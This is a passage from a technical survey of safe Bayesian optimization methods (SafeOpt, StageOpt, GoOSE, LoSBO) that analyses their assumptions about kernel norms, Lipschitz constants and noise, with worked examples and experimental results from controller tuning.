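Even 38,000 trials are far more than this problem needs. Without a GP, a learner could measure each newly certified decision 51 times and average the results. With noise of this size, all the averages would be within 0.05 of the true values with probability above 95%, even if all 13 decisions were measured. That is accurate enough to certify the whole reachable set and find its optimum after 8 × 51 = 408 trials. The theorem's bound is loose because its proof counts, for every stage, all the trials needed to reduce the uncertainty to ε, as if earlier measurements were of no use. A GP is worth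 using in larger problems, where one measurement is informative about many decisions.

### When the bound is finite

γ grows with the number of trials, and the theorem gives a finite t\* only if t/(βₜγₜ) grows without bound. Both versions of the scaling factor β grow at least in proportion to γ, so βγ grows like γ², apart from logarithmic factors. The bound is therefore finite if γ grows more slowly than √t by more than logarithmic factors.

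For a squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, γₜ grows no faster than (log t)^(d+1), and for a linear kernel no faster than d log t, as Srinivas and colleagues showed. Both always satisfy the condition. Matérn kernels describe rougher functions, about which there is more to learn. Vakili, Khezeli and Picheny (2020), in *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits*, improved the known rates for them. For smoothness ν, *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* (2021) states the result as

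γₜ = O( t^(d/(2ν+d)) (log t)^(2ν/(2ν+d)) ).

Squaring this gives t the exponent 2d/(2ν + d), which is below 1 exactly when d < 2ν. The older rate, which *On Lower Bounds for Standard and Robust Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) quotes, has d(d + 1) in place of d in the exponent, so it requires d(d + 1) < 2ν. For the quadrotor kernel, which has ν = 3/2, the argument covers only one controller gain under the older rate and two under the newer rate. It doesn't cover three, and a sharper estimate of γ wouldn't change that, because the newer rate matches the known lower bounds up to logarithms.

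The condition also determines how quickly the bound t\* grows as the required accuracy ε gets smaller. Ignoring logarithms, t\* grows like (1/ε²) raised to the power (2ν + d)/(2ν − d). With ν = 3/2, halving ε multiplies the bound by 16 for one gain and by 1,024 for two gains.

These rates hold for continuous domains, such as all gains between two limits. On a finite set, Sui and colleagues note that

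γₜ ≤ |D| log( 1 + σ⁻² t |D| maxₓ k(x, x) ).

This grows only logarithmically in t, so its square grows more slowly than t and the bound is finite for every kernel. Intuitively, a learner that has measured every decision many times learns very little from another measurement.

But a finite number of trials can still be enormous. If we use this estimate for the 13 decisions, with a prior variance of 1, instead of fixing γ at 5, the later scaling factor gives about 33 million trials. For a 50 × 50 grid, γ could exceed 60,000 after a million trials under the same estimate, so the kernel's own rate is much more useful on a fine grid, provided that d < 2ν. Even with that rate, the theorem needs a finite set, because the factor |R̄₀(S₀)| would normally be infinite on a continuous domain.

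### StageOpt: expand first, then optimize

SafeOpt chooses between enlarging the certified set and improving the answer by comparing the widths of confidence intervals. This comparison is arbitrary when the objective and the constraint have different units, such as a gripping force and a temperature. StageOpt avoids it by doing the two tasks in sequence. It first tries only possible expanders, choosing the one whose safety is most uncertain, until their widths are below ε. Then it runs GP-UCB within the certified set.

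Its first theorem has the same form as SafeOpt's but uses the tighter scaling factor from the introduction, which multiplies the standard deviation directly. In the example, this bounds the first stage at about 15,800 trials. With the same numbers and an objective tolerance ζ of 0.1, the second theorem bounds the second stage at about 32,500 more, regardless of the size of the set. SafeOpt with the tighter factor would need at most 15,800 trials for both tasks together, so these bounds show no reduction in trials from separating them.

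StageOpt's measured advantage over SafeOpt is also modest. Sui and colleagues compared the two on a 25 × 25 grid, with ten seeds for each of 30 random combinations of objective and constraints. The constraints varied only a tenth as much as the objective, which made SafeOpt's comparison of widths less meaningful. StageOpt ended its first stage when the certified set had not grown for ten iterations, or after 80 iterations at the latest. Over 100 iterations, it enlarged the safe region at least as fast as SafeOpt and reached a good decision sooner, with one constraint and with three. A constrained optimizer limited to 0.1% risk per round, to match the total risk of 10%, was too cautious to find the best decision.

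StageOpt's second stage can use any optimizer, which is a practical advantage. In the clinical test, a version of StageOpt chose stimulation patterns based on preferences between them instead of numerical scores. It tried no unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its results surpassed those of the physicians' best choice.

### GoOSE: certify only what the task needs

GoOSE investigates the safety of an optimizer's proposals only when necessary. The optimizer may propose anything in an optimistic set, which contains every decision that would be reachable if the true values equaled the upper bounds minus the tolerance ε.

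The table of intervals can also describe a constraint that is separate from the objective. If the optimizer then proposes decision 2, GoOSE tries it at once. If it proposes decision 4, GoOSE first measures the constraint at decision 3, the only certified decision that could be used to certify it. With ε = 0.15, GoOSE would drop decision 4 and request another proposal as soon as the upper bound at decision 3 fell below 1.15. When no certified decision is close enough to show directly whether the proposal can be certified, GoOSE ranks the uncertain decisions by how useful they are as intermediate steps and starts with the most useful one it can learn about. It also applies the certification rule repeatedly within a round. If each decision in a chain can be used to certify the next, GoOSE certifies the whole chain at once, whereas SafeOpt's rule adds one decision per round.

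Turchetta and colleagues prove that GoOSE is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever ranking it uses. The number of safety measurements has a bound like SafeOpt's, proportional to |R̄₀(S₀)|/ε², but GoOSE needs that many only if the optimizer keeps proposing new decisions. They also prove, as a corollary, that for some set between R̄_ε(S₀) and R̄₀(S₀), the proposals GoOSE ends up trying are the ones the optimizer would have made if it had been given that set from the start. Any convergence guarantee for the optimizer therefore still holds, apart from the extra safety measurements.

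In tests on 40 random functions in one dimension and ten in two, GoOSE with GP-UCB as its optimizer had a lower average shortfall than SafeOpt and StageOpt. The difference was larger in two dimensions, where the safe region has a longer boundary and most of it is irrelevant to finding the maximum.

GoOSE's savings were clearest when it searched for safe paths to a given goal. On 800 random grid maps, it needed 2.5 times fewer measurements than an earlier method that explores the whole safe region. On 64 routes through real Martian terrain, where a simulated rover had to avoid steep slopes, it needed 30% as many measurements as that earlier method. A competing method without a completeness guarantee needed 38% as many measurements as the full exploration and about five times the full exploration's computing time, although its rover travelled far less than GoOSE's. These runs used a fixed β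 of 3 and no Lipschitz constant, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them.

### Measuring what is most informative

SafeOpt and StageOpt pick the most uncertain candidate, and GoOSE does the same among those relevant to its target. But uncertainty about a certified decision matters only if resolving it would reveal something about the decisions outside. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, measure this directly. For an untried decision z, they consider the yes-or-no question of whether z is feasible. With the threshold at 0, the uncertainty about the answer is approximately

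Ĥ(z) = log 2 · exp( −(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π log 2) ),

which is highest when the predicted value is exactly at the threshold. The algorithm computes how much a measurement at x would reduce this quantity on average, and tries the certified x with the largest reduction for any z.

In the example from the introduction, with measurements at 0 and 1, both seeds have a standard deviation of 0.29, so a rule based on uncertainty alone can't distinguish between them. If the goal is to learn whether x = 2 is feasible, the seeds differ. The uncertainty Ĥ at x = 2 is 0.68, close to the maximum of 0.69. Another measurement at 1 would reduce it by 0.013 on average, and another at 0 by 0.002, so the nearer seed is about seven times as informative. A rule that compares these reductions can compute them from the GP alone, without a Lipschitz constant.

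Without L, the reachability operator also needs a new definition. The 2022 paper avoids the issue and proves only that if the certified set stops growing, the variance everywhere in it eventually falls below any ε, which doesn't rule out the set stopping too early. The 2024 paper defines a reachable set in terms of the GP itself. One step adds every decision that would be certified under every GP whose band is valid and determines the constraint to within ε on the current set. For a finite D, the paper proves that the method certifies everything that repeated steps can reach. With a slightly simplified form of max-value entropy search, the method also learns the value of the best reachable decision to any accuracy.

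The two benchmarks are hard to compare, since one depends on L and the other on how a GP generalizes from every possible data set. The new bound on the number of trials is also weaker in its dependence on ε. With β and γ held fixed, it grows exponentially as ε shrinks, while SafeOpt's grows like 1/ε². This is because a decision far above the threshold is almost certainly feasible, so measuring it yields very little information about feasibility, and the rule selects it very late.

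Bottero and colleagues found in experiments that the benefit of their method depended on the problem. Their combined method and SafeOpt performed about equally well on the 50 random functions in two dimensions. The combined method did better on a one-dimensional function whose best region lies beyond a stretch where the constraint almost touches the threshold. SafeOpt crossed that stretch quickly only with a suitable value of L, and values that were too high or too low delayed it. The new method also did better in four and six dimensions when one half of the domain was noisier than the other. SafeOpt-style rules measured both halves about equally often, whereas the information criterion accounts for noise and favoured the half where each measurement was more informative.

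## Assuming a kernel and a bound on the function's norm

SafeOpt's confidence band is valid only if the user has described the unknown function correctly. Before the first trial, the user picks a kernel k and a number B and assumes that

f ∈ H_k and ‖f‖_k ≤ B,

where H_k is the RKHS of k and ‖f‖_k is the norm of f in that space. This combines three claims: the kernel family is right (for example, Matérn with ν = 3/2), the length scale is right, and B is large enough.

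Nobody can check B separately from the other two, because the same function has different norms under different kernels. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler, 2026) lists exact norms for some simple functions on the interval from −1 to 1. With a rough Matérn kernel (ν = 1/2), sin(2πx) has a norm of 4.5. With ν = 3/2, the smoothness chosen for the quadrotor, its norm is 21.2, so B = 5 is a valid bound under the first kernel but much too small under the second. The absolute value of x has a norm of 1.5 under the first kernel and an infinite norm under the second, because of its kink at zero.

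The length scale can have the same effect. The bump f(x) = exp(−x²/2) has a norm of 1 under a squared exponential kernel with length scale 1. With length scale ℓ, its squared norm is

1 / (ℓ √(2 − ℓ²)) for ℓ < √2,

and it is infinite for any longer length scale. At half the right length scale the norm is 1.23, so a slightly larger B is enough. At 1.5 times the right length scale, no B is large enough. (On a finite set of decisions every norm is finite, but here it would grow without limit as the grid became finer.) Matérn kernels are more forgiving, since changing the length scale changes the norms but not which functions have a finite norm. For ν = 3/2 in one dimension, a length scale four times too long can make the norm up to eight times larger.

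*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls membership in the RKHS a generally unrestrictive assumption, because many kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. Fiedler and colleagues consider the assumption much more delicate. The approximation argument leaves out the norm. For example, √(x² + a²) is within a of |x| everywhere, and its norm under the ν = 3/2 kernel is finite. But the norm grows from about 5.8 at a = 0.01 to about 54 at a = 0.0001, so a closer approximation needs a larger norm bound B.

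### Functions drawn from the GP are outside its RKHS

In general, functions drawn from a GP don't satisfy the assumption for that GP's own kernel, however large B is.

To see why, take a function f drawn from the GP and look at its values at n points. Let K be the matrix of covariances between those points and v the vector of values. Among all functions in the RKHS that pass through these values, the one with the smallest norm has squared norm

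vᵀ K⁻¹ v.

As Wenzel and colleagues explain, f belongs to the RKHS exactly when this quantity stays below a fixed limit for every choice of points. But v is normally distributed with covariance K, so vᵀK⁻¹v is distributed like the sum of n squared independent standard normal variables, which has mean n. The smallest possible norm is therefore about √n, or 10 for 100 points and 100 for 10,000. It grows without limit as points are added, so the draw has an infinite norm. The exceptions are kernels whose RKHS has finitely many dimensions, such as the linear kernel.

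The Bayesian and frequentist assumptions therefore describe different functions. A typical draw from the GP is rougher than any function in the RKHS, which has probability zero under the prior, so the frequentist theorem does not cover such a draw. On a finite set D, a draw has a finite norm, typically about √|D|. The 2015 tests of SafeOpt used draws on a 50 × 50 grid, for which a valid B would have been around 50.

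The GP's predicted mean, by contrast, always lies in the RKHS because it is a weighted sum of finitely many copies of the kernel. The mean is usually smoother than the draws.

### A scaling factor that can be computed

If the assumption holds, Fiedler and colleagues recommend a scaling factor that they trace to a doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori:

βₜ = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + Kₜ/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) )

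λ is the noise variance used in the GP formulas, and R limits the size of the actual noise. If the user sets λ = R², the fraction R/√λ is 1. Kₜ is the matrix of covariances among the measured points. The logarithm of the determinant is twice the information gain of the data collected so far, so it grows quickly when the learner measures new regions and slowly when it repeats similar measurements. The last term increases with the confidence level. B accounts for the error that would remain without noise, since a function of norm B can differ from the GP's mean by at most B standard deviations if the measurements are exact.

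In the running example, the factor of 4.7 is the sum of B = 1 and a square root equal to 3.7. Under the root, the determinant contributes 4.4 and the confidence level 9.2. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001 would raise the factor only to 5.8, whereas raising B to 10 would increase it to 13.7. A cautious choice of δ therefore increases the factor much less than a cautious choice of B.

Fiedler and colleagues call SafeOpt with this factor Real-β-SafeOpt. The determinant takes a lot of computation for large data sets, but safe optimization usually involves few trials. As far as they know, nobody had run a SafeOpt-type algorithm with a proven factor before.

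### What a wrong β or B does

They first tested how often the rule of thumb β = 2 gives a wrong band. They generated 100 functions with norm 10 under a squared exponential kernel and, for each function, 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements. The GP had the right kernel, length scale and noise variance. On average, a function left the band at one or more points in 2,727 of its 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, so the failure rate depended heavily on the function.

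A wrong band doesn't always lead to a violation, because the error may be in a region the learner never tries. So they also ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on a single function, with a Lipschitz constant 10% above the steepest slope found on a fine grid. Violations occurred in 2,862 runs with β = 2. Real-β-SafeOpt with δ = 0.01 had none when B was set to the correct value of 10. With B = 2.5, it had violations in 1,338 runs, although the formula was supposed to limit them to about 100.

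Fiedler and colleagues chose this function because it showed many violations, so 28.62% is not a typical failure rate. They defend the choice on the ground that the guarantee has to hold for every function that satisfies the assumption. The results for 100 functions, with 10,000 runs each, put it in context:

| Setting | Runs that never started exploring | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
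|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| B = 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| B = 20 (too large) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |

Setting the bound too low makes exploration less safe, while setting it too high makes it less complete. With B = 2.5, the violation rate was below the permitted 1% on average but 13 times that limit for the worst function, so someone who looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that the guarantee held. Even with the correct bound, nearly a third of the runs did not explore at all, and with twice that bound, more than two thirds did not.

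SafeOpt's completeness theorem still applies with B = 20, because 20 is a valid bound, but the search needs more trials. Suppose the learner measures only one seed, with noise variance 0.1 and δ = 0.01, until the band there extends at most 0.5 to either side of the mean. This takes 9 measurements with B = 1, 79 with B = 10 and 233 with B = 20. With a budget of 20 or 50 trials, the search may end before the learner can certify anything new.

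Overestimating B does more damage when B also replaces the Lipschitz constant, as in the kernel-distance rule of Tokmak and colleagues. Suppose the lower bound at a certified decision is 1 above the threshold and the kernel is squared exponential with variance 1. The learner can then certify decisions up to 1.18 length scales away with B = 1, 0.20 with B = 5 and 0.04 with B = 25. Under this rule, a larger B shrinks the reachable set, and more measurements don't restore it.

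### Wrong length scale and wrong kernel family

In further tests, Fiedler and colleagues gave Real-β-SafeOpt the true norm, 10, but the wrong kernel. They again used 100 functions with 10,000 runs each, and every run lasted 20 iterations.

In the first of these tests, the functions came from a Matérn space and the GP used a length scale four times too long. The published paper reports violations in 12.57% of all runs and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. Both figures also appear in the preprint, but they can't both be right, because the average over all functions can't exceed the rate for the worst one. Whichever is wrong, at least one function had a violation in more than 9% of its runs, although δ was 1%.

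The violations are not surprising, because the norm of 10 was correct only for the original kernel. If that kernel was the one with ν = 3/2, the norm under the longer length scale could be as high as 80. SafeOpt also used a long length scale with the original norm when it exceeded its limit in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.

A length scale one fifth of the true value slowed the search more than the long one did. B = 10 may be too small here too, since the norm can rise by a factor of up to √5, or about 2.2. But a short length scale also makes the GP much less certain away from its data, which favors safety.

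Fiedler and colleagues also modelled functions from the Matérn space with ν = 3/2 using a squared exponential kernel of the same length scale. The results looked essentially the same as with the right kernel. The theory would suggest the opposite, because many Matérn functions are not smooth enough to have a finite norm under the squared exponential kernel. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that the right length scale mattered more than the right kernel family. Twenty measurements in one dimension may also be too few to show how rough a function is at fine scales. Although the runs went well, the theorem's guarantee does not apply in this case.

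### Why engineers can't simply supply B

There are several formulas for the RKHS norm. For many kernels, it is a weighted sum over the frequencies in the function, with high frequencies weighted most heavily. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these formulas and found no practically relevant example of anyone using one to derive a value for B from realistic prior knowledge. An engineer may know how sharply a motor responds to a change in gain, but not the complete frequency content of an unmeasured performance function.

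The engineer also cannot tune B by trial and error, because those trials must already be safe. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice if it depends on such a bound. It proposes basing safety on limits on slope and noise instead. The journal paper by Fiedler and colleagues treats the successful hardware experiments as evidence only of cautious behaviour.

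### Estimating the norm from random functions

Data alone give only a lower limit on the norm. Suppose exact measurements in the running example are 1.0 at x = 0 and 0.6 at x = 1. The smoothest function through both points has norm 1.0, so the true function's norm is at least 1.0. A function that dips to −1 at x = 0.5 also fits both measurements, but its norm is 10.8. Any upper limit therefore needs another assumption.

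Tokmak and colleagues get theirs from random functions. In each round, their algorithm does the following:

1. It generates 1,000 random functions, each a weighted sum of at least 500 copies of the kernel when the search covers the whole domain. It chooses some of the weights so that the function fits the measurements up to noise, and draws the rest at random between −1 and 1.
2. It computes the norms of these functions, discards the largest few and takes the largest remaining norm as its estimate of B. With their settings it can discard about 78 of the 1,000.
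3. It keeps the smallest estimate from all rounds so far and uses it in the determinant formula.

A neural network supplies an additional estimate that can only make step 2 more cautious, and the theorem does not depend on it.

The new assumption is that the norms of the true function and the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that this imposes a prior on f and essentially makes the setting Bayesian. The prior depends on the details of step 1. Before any data constrain it, a sum of 500 terms with weights between −1 and 1 has an average squared norm of about 167, or a norm of roughly 13. Allowing weights between −2 and 2 would double that norm. Instead of guessing B, the user chooses a distribution that largely determines it.

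The theorem covers only safety. With 99% confidence in the sample of random functions, a run is safe in every round with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 89%, where 0.9 is the probability that the estimated norm is large enough.

The extension from one round to all rounds is doubtful, however. The algorithm keeps the smallest estimate, which is more likely to be too low than any single estimate. If 30 estimates each had an independent 10% chance of being too low, the smallest would be too low 96% of the time. The estimates are actually closely related, so the risk should be much lower. But the proof bounds the risk over all rounds by the risk in one round, and this bound doesn't follow from the result for a fixed round. Dividing the 10% among the rounds, as the work on noise models does with part of its risk, would fix this, but by round 30 the algorithm would need nearly 100,000 random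 functions.

In a numerical check on 200 functions, the estimate was too low for only two. The test functions had norms between 1 and 10, below the typical starting norm of the random functions, so the check provides little evidence about functions that are more complex than the prior suggests.

The algorithm also estimates separate norms for small regions around each trial. A function often changes most sharply where it is unsafe. For example, a controller can be stable at one setting and make the system diverge at a nearly identical one, and this sharp change raises the norm over the whole domain. A learner that stays away from the sharp change can use the smaller norm of its own region.

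In a one-dimensional example with true norm 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe decisions when the norm was guessed to be 1, and failed to find the optimum in the available iterations when the guess was 25. The new algorithm found the optimum and stayed safe. Tokmak and colleagues then took controllers trained in six simulated environments, altered the environments (for example by adding wind to a lunar landing task), and let each algorithm learn a correction of one to eight numbers. Their algorithm improved the reward in all six without a violation. SafeOpt often violated the constraint when the guess was small, and mostly explored very little or stopped early when it was large.

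This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the norm estimate. In the environments with six and eight parameters, SafeOpt made little progress even with a small norm because its grid was too coarse. The new algorithm used a separate, finer grid in each region. On a real Furuta pendulum, it tuned two controller gains over 30 iterations and clearly improved the controller without an unsafe trial. Tokmak and colleagues leave a proof of optimality to future work, so the method has no completeness guarantee yet.

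### Extrapolating the norm from a dense grid

Wenzel and colleagues avoid the random prior but need much more access to the function. They evaluate it without noise on finer and finer grids and compute the norm of the smoothest function through each set of values. These norms rise towards the true one. If the function is somewhat smoother than its RKHS requires, the remaining gap shrinks like a power of the grid spacing. This faster convergence is called superconvergence. Their first algorithm fits the curve

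‖sₕ‖² ≈ c − c′ hᵖ

to the results, where sₕ is the smoothest function for grid spacing h, and takes √c as the norm. The second fits the differences between successive grids and adds up all the differences still to come, with some slack, to get an upper bound.

The theory covers Matérn and similar kernels, but not the squared exponential. It also applies only as the spacing tends to zero, so both algorithms are partly heuristic on any finite grid, as Wenzel and colleagues acknowledge.

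The results are very accurate. For sin(2πx) with the ν = 3/2 kernel, the true norm is 21.192, the estimate is 21.190 and the upper bound is 21.288. The paper states that the second algorithm always gives an upper bound, but it fails to do so in one of the paper's 16 cases with a known finite norm. For sin(2πx) with the ν = 1/2 kernel, the bound is 4.49873, slightly below the true norm of 4.49880. An error this small would hardly matter in an application, but it confirms that the bound is not a strict guarantee.

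The method guarantees neither safe nor complete exploration. It requires evaluating the function at every point on a dense grid, and a learner that could do that safely would not need safe exploration. The method is useful when evaluations are harmless but the final approximation must be accurate. In the paper's example, the function is a chemical reactor controller that solves an optimization problem at every step, and the aim is to replace it with a formula that is faster to evaluate. With an estimated norm of 46.0, the error bound for an approximation built from 50 points held everywhere on a 100 × 100 grid. For a robot, the evaluations could be run in a simulator, but the user would then have to assume that the real system's norm is no larger than the simulator's.

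### Unknown length scales

Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed the quadrotor's length scales in advance, partly because fitting them to the data by maximum likelihood can give poor results when the same model decides where to measure. This is a particular risk for a safe learner, because its first measurements all lie near the seed and may be almost equal. A long length scale fits such data well, but it also narrows the confidence band in places the learner has not visited.

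One alternative is to treat the length scale as random. *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications* (2021) assumes that the length scales are drawn from a known distribution and that the function is then drawn from a GP with those length scales. The prior and the data together narrow the range of plausible length scales, and the error bound has to cover that range. Its reason for using the Bayesian setting is that there seems to be no comparable way to narrow the range for a fixed function. Such a bound can support a safety guarantee, but only one that averages over the assumed distribution, and it doesn't establish completeness.

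*No-Regret Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2019) also assumes a fixed function. Its algorithm, a version of GP-UCB, gradually shortens the length scales and raises B, so that the set of functions it allows for grows until it includes the true one. From then on, the average shortfall from the optimum tends to zero. If the starting length scale is 2, the bump function's norm is infinite until the algorithm has shortened the length scale to less than 1.41, and until then the band has no guarantee. This is acceptable in a search for the optimum, where early mistakes have little effect on the long-run average, but not for safety, because the learner is least cautious at the start, when it knows least. Tokmak and colleagues also point out that the method provides no way to tell when the set has become large enough.

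*Bayesian Optimisation with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2024) improves the bounds on the shortfall when the length scale is unknown. It dismisses an earlier method as no better than always using the shortest plausible length scale, but that naive choice is attractive for safety. With common kernels, if f has norm B under the true length scale, its norm under one that is c times shorter is at most c^(d/2) B in d dimensions. If the true length scale is between 0.1 and 0.4 in a two-dimensional problem, a user can set the length scale to 0.1 and multiply B by 4, and the band will be valid throughout that range. This makes the band wider and the search slower, and the user still needs the original B.

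### Kernels that are only approximately right

A user can also allow for a function outside the RKHS, if it is known to stay within a distance e of some function inside with norm at most B. Each measurement then contains an extra error of up to e. After t measurements, these errors can shift the GP's mean by at most e√(t/λ) standard deviations, so the band

μₜ(x) ± [ (βₜ + e√(t/λ)) σₜ(x) + e ]

still contains the true function. With e = 0.01, λ = 0.1 and 100 measurements, the correction adds 0.32 to the scaling factor. If the noise variance is only 0.0001, it adds 10.

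This makes the approximation argument usable for safety. For example, e = 0.01 and B = 5.8 give a valid band for the absolute value of x with the ν = 3/2 kernel. But the user must now know two numbers instead of one. The corrections also keep the band at least about 2e wide on either side of the mean, however many measurements the learner takes, so the learner may never certify decisions that are safe by a smaller margin. Fiedler and colleagues warn that existing optimization methods for misspecified kernels may also try unsafe decisions.

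## Assumptions about slope and noise

Engineers have little basis for choosing a norm bound, but they often know roughly how much a controller's performance changes when a gain changes by 0.1, and how far off a sensor can be. A safety guarantee can use bounds on these two quantities instead, as long as both bounds are correct.

### What a wrong slope limit does

In the example with 13 decisions, the smallest correct Lipschitz constant is 1. Suppose the learner assumes some other L and knows the exact value of every decision it has certified (ε = 0). Starting from decision 1, it certifies the following:

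| Assumed L | Certified decisions | Best certified value | All feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 to 12 | 3.0 | no |
| 0.8 | 0 to 8 | 2.4 | no |
| 0.9 to 1.1 | 0 to 7 | 2.4 | yes |
| 1.15 | 0 to 3 | 1.5 | yes |
| 1.25 | 1 only | 1.2 | yes |

With L = 1.25, the seed's value of 1.2 guarantees safety only within a distance of 0.96, so the learner can't certify either neighbour. It stays at the seed, whose value is half the reachable optimum, and further measurements don't help because that value is already known exactly.

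With L = 0.6, the value of 2.4 at decision 5 appears to certify every decision within a distance of 4, including decision 8, whose true value is −0.3. SafeOpt would probably try decision 8 soon, because an untried decision has a wide confidence interval. It would also reach decision 12, where the value is 3.0, so anyone who looked only at the final answer would think the search had gone well. With L = 0.8, the learner takes the same risk at decision 8 but gains nothing from it. An L of 0.9 is also wrong, but in this example every decision it certifies is safe.

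### Why the run itself can't supply L

The slopes between tried decisions give only a lower limit on L. Suppose the learner knows the values of decisions 0 to 3 exactly. The steepest slope among them is 0.8, between 0 and 1. If the learner uses 0.8 as L, it certifies decision 4 and then decision 5. The slope from 4 to 5 is 0.7, so the estimate stays at 0.8, and the learner then certifies decision 8 from decision 5. A safety factor of 10% would prevent this, but the learner can't tell from the data how large the factor must be. The slope of 1 occurs only between decisions 9 and 11, on the far side of the infeasible decision, so even a learner that knew the whole reachable set exactly would estimate L as 0.9.

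Noise makes estimates of the slope worse, because it can hide a steep slope or make one appear where there is none. Fiedler and colleagues point out that methods for estimating Lipschitz constants exist but need measurements, which must already be safe.

L therefore has to come from another source, such as physical knowledge, a detailed simulation or earlier data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* describes a procedure that draws pairs of points from an existing data set, records the steepest slope among them, and repeats this many times. It then fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima and takes that upper end as L. The result can exceed every slope in the data, but it is still a statistical estimate and can't account for a steep region that the data set misses. Stenger and colleagues note that finding an upper bound on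 L is not trivial in practice.

### LoSBO

Fiedler and colleagues built an algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), whose safety depends only on a feasible seed set, L and a number E that the size of the noise never exceeds. After measuring yₜ at xₜ, LoSBO certifies every decision x with

yₜ − E − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ h.

SafeOpt uses the GP's lower confidence bound at xₜ where LoSBO uses yₜ − E. LoSBO uses the GP only to help choose which certified decision to try next.

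The safety proof is the same induction as before, with yₜ − E as the lower bound. If a measurement at a feasible xₜ certifies x, then f(xₜ) ≥ yₜ − E because the noise is at most E, and therefore

f(x) ≥ f(xₜ) − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ yₜ − E − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ h.

LoSBO's safety guarantee is deterministic, so no step can fail by chance. Its proof doesn't use the kernel, the norm bound or β. Refitting the length scale or changing β in the middle of a run could make SafeOpt unsafe, but it affects only how well LoSBO explores.

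Fiedler and colleagues tested LoSBO on the same 100 functions as SafeOpt. LoSBO had 0% violations, 0.018% of its runs never started exploring, and its final performance averaged 90.90%. SafeOpt with the correct norm bound was also safe, but nearly a third of its runs never started and its final performance was about eight percentage points lower. LoSBO used β = 2, which made its exploration less conservative without affecting safety.

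The conditions suited LoSBO. It received an L computed from the true function, with a 10% margin. Each seed also came from the interval around the function's maximum where it stays at least E above the threshold, so no infeasible gap separated the seed from the best decision.

LoSBO needs a grid of decisions, which limits it to about three dimensions. A variant called LoS-GP-UCB needs no grid. Each measurement certifies a ball of radius (yₜ − E − h)/L as safe, and LoS-GP-UCB searches these balls with an ordinary optimizer. In one-dimensional tests it did slightly worse than LoSBO but better than SafeOpt with a proven band.

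*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari et al., 2025) extended LoSBO to several constraints and used it to tune the steering controller of an Opel Astra that drove itself around a test track at up to about 55 km/h. The car had to stay within 2 metres of its path. It also had to turn no faster than 0.2 radians per second after a simulated sideways jolt of 1 metre, because some settings that worked well in corners made the car oscillate on the straight. The team set the slope limits from simulations and expert knowledge. Tuning one parameter for 15 laps improved the objective by 70%, and tuning three for 13 laps improved it by about 28% over that run's starting point, with no constraint violations in either run.

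A fault in the communication protocol sent some false measurements to the optimizer during these drives. Menn and colleagues conclude that the method was robust to these errors. The theorem doesn't support that conclusion, because a transmission error can exceed E, and a falsely high value could have led the method to certify a dangerous setting as safe.

### What LoSBO can never certify

SafeOpt's completeness proof works because SafeOpt certifies new decisions using the GP's lower bound, which rises as the GP learns. LoSBO instead certifies them using individual measurements. Even if its GP has determined the value of decision 3 to within 0.01, LoSBO still needs a single measurement there of at least 1 + E to certify decision 4. Fiedler and colleagues report that this step of the 2015 proof does not hold for LoSBO. They suspect that LoSBO fails to explore properly in some cases, though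 they saw no such cases in their experiments.

The definition of the certified set also implies a limit that no rule for choosing decisions can overcome. Suppose the real noise never exceeds some b smaller than E. Then every measurement satisfies yₜ ≤ f(xₜ) + b, so LoSBO can certify x from xₜ only if

f(xₜ) − (E − b) − L·d(xₜ, x) ≥ h.

This is the test in the reachability operator, with tolerance E − b. By induction, LoSBO can never certify anything outside the reachable set for that tolerance.

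A gap between E and b can be deliberate. If E = b, the learner may try a feasible decision just above the threshold and measure a value below it, which looks like a violation and might trigger an emergency stop. Setting E = 2b, as Fiedler and colleagues did in their tests, prevents this. In the example, suppose b = 0.15 and E = 0.3. The highest possible measurement at decision 3 is 1.25, and subtracting 0.3 leaves 0.95, too little to certify decision 4. If E were 0.15 and the noise uniform, one measurement in three at decision 3 would be high enough. The gap therefore lowers the attainable optimum from 2.4 to 1.5. In the published tests, b was 0.01 and E was 0.02, so the gap probably had little effect.

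### From bounded to heavy-tailed noise

LoSBO's proof allows any noise within the bound E, even if it is biased or an adversary chooses it. The 2015 SafeOpt theorem needs bounded noise with mean zero, because the GP averages measurements. If a sensor always reads 0.05 too high, the GP's confidence band narrows around a wrong value as more data come in.

Most later proofs, including those for StageOpt and for SafeOpt with several constraints, assume sub-Gaussian noise. Noise is sub-Gaussian with parameter R if, given the past,

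E[exp(λεₜ)] ≤ exp(λ²R²/2) for every real number λ.

Here E denotes the expected value and εₜ the noise in round t. The proven scaling factors rely on this exact form of the tail condition, which also forces the noise to have mean zero. The condition covers normal noise and all bounded noise with mean zero. The user must know R, and an R that is too small narrows the band. In the introduction's running example, the proven factor was 4.7, but it would have to be about 12 if the noise were really three times as large as assumed.

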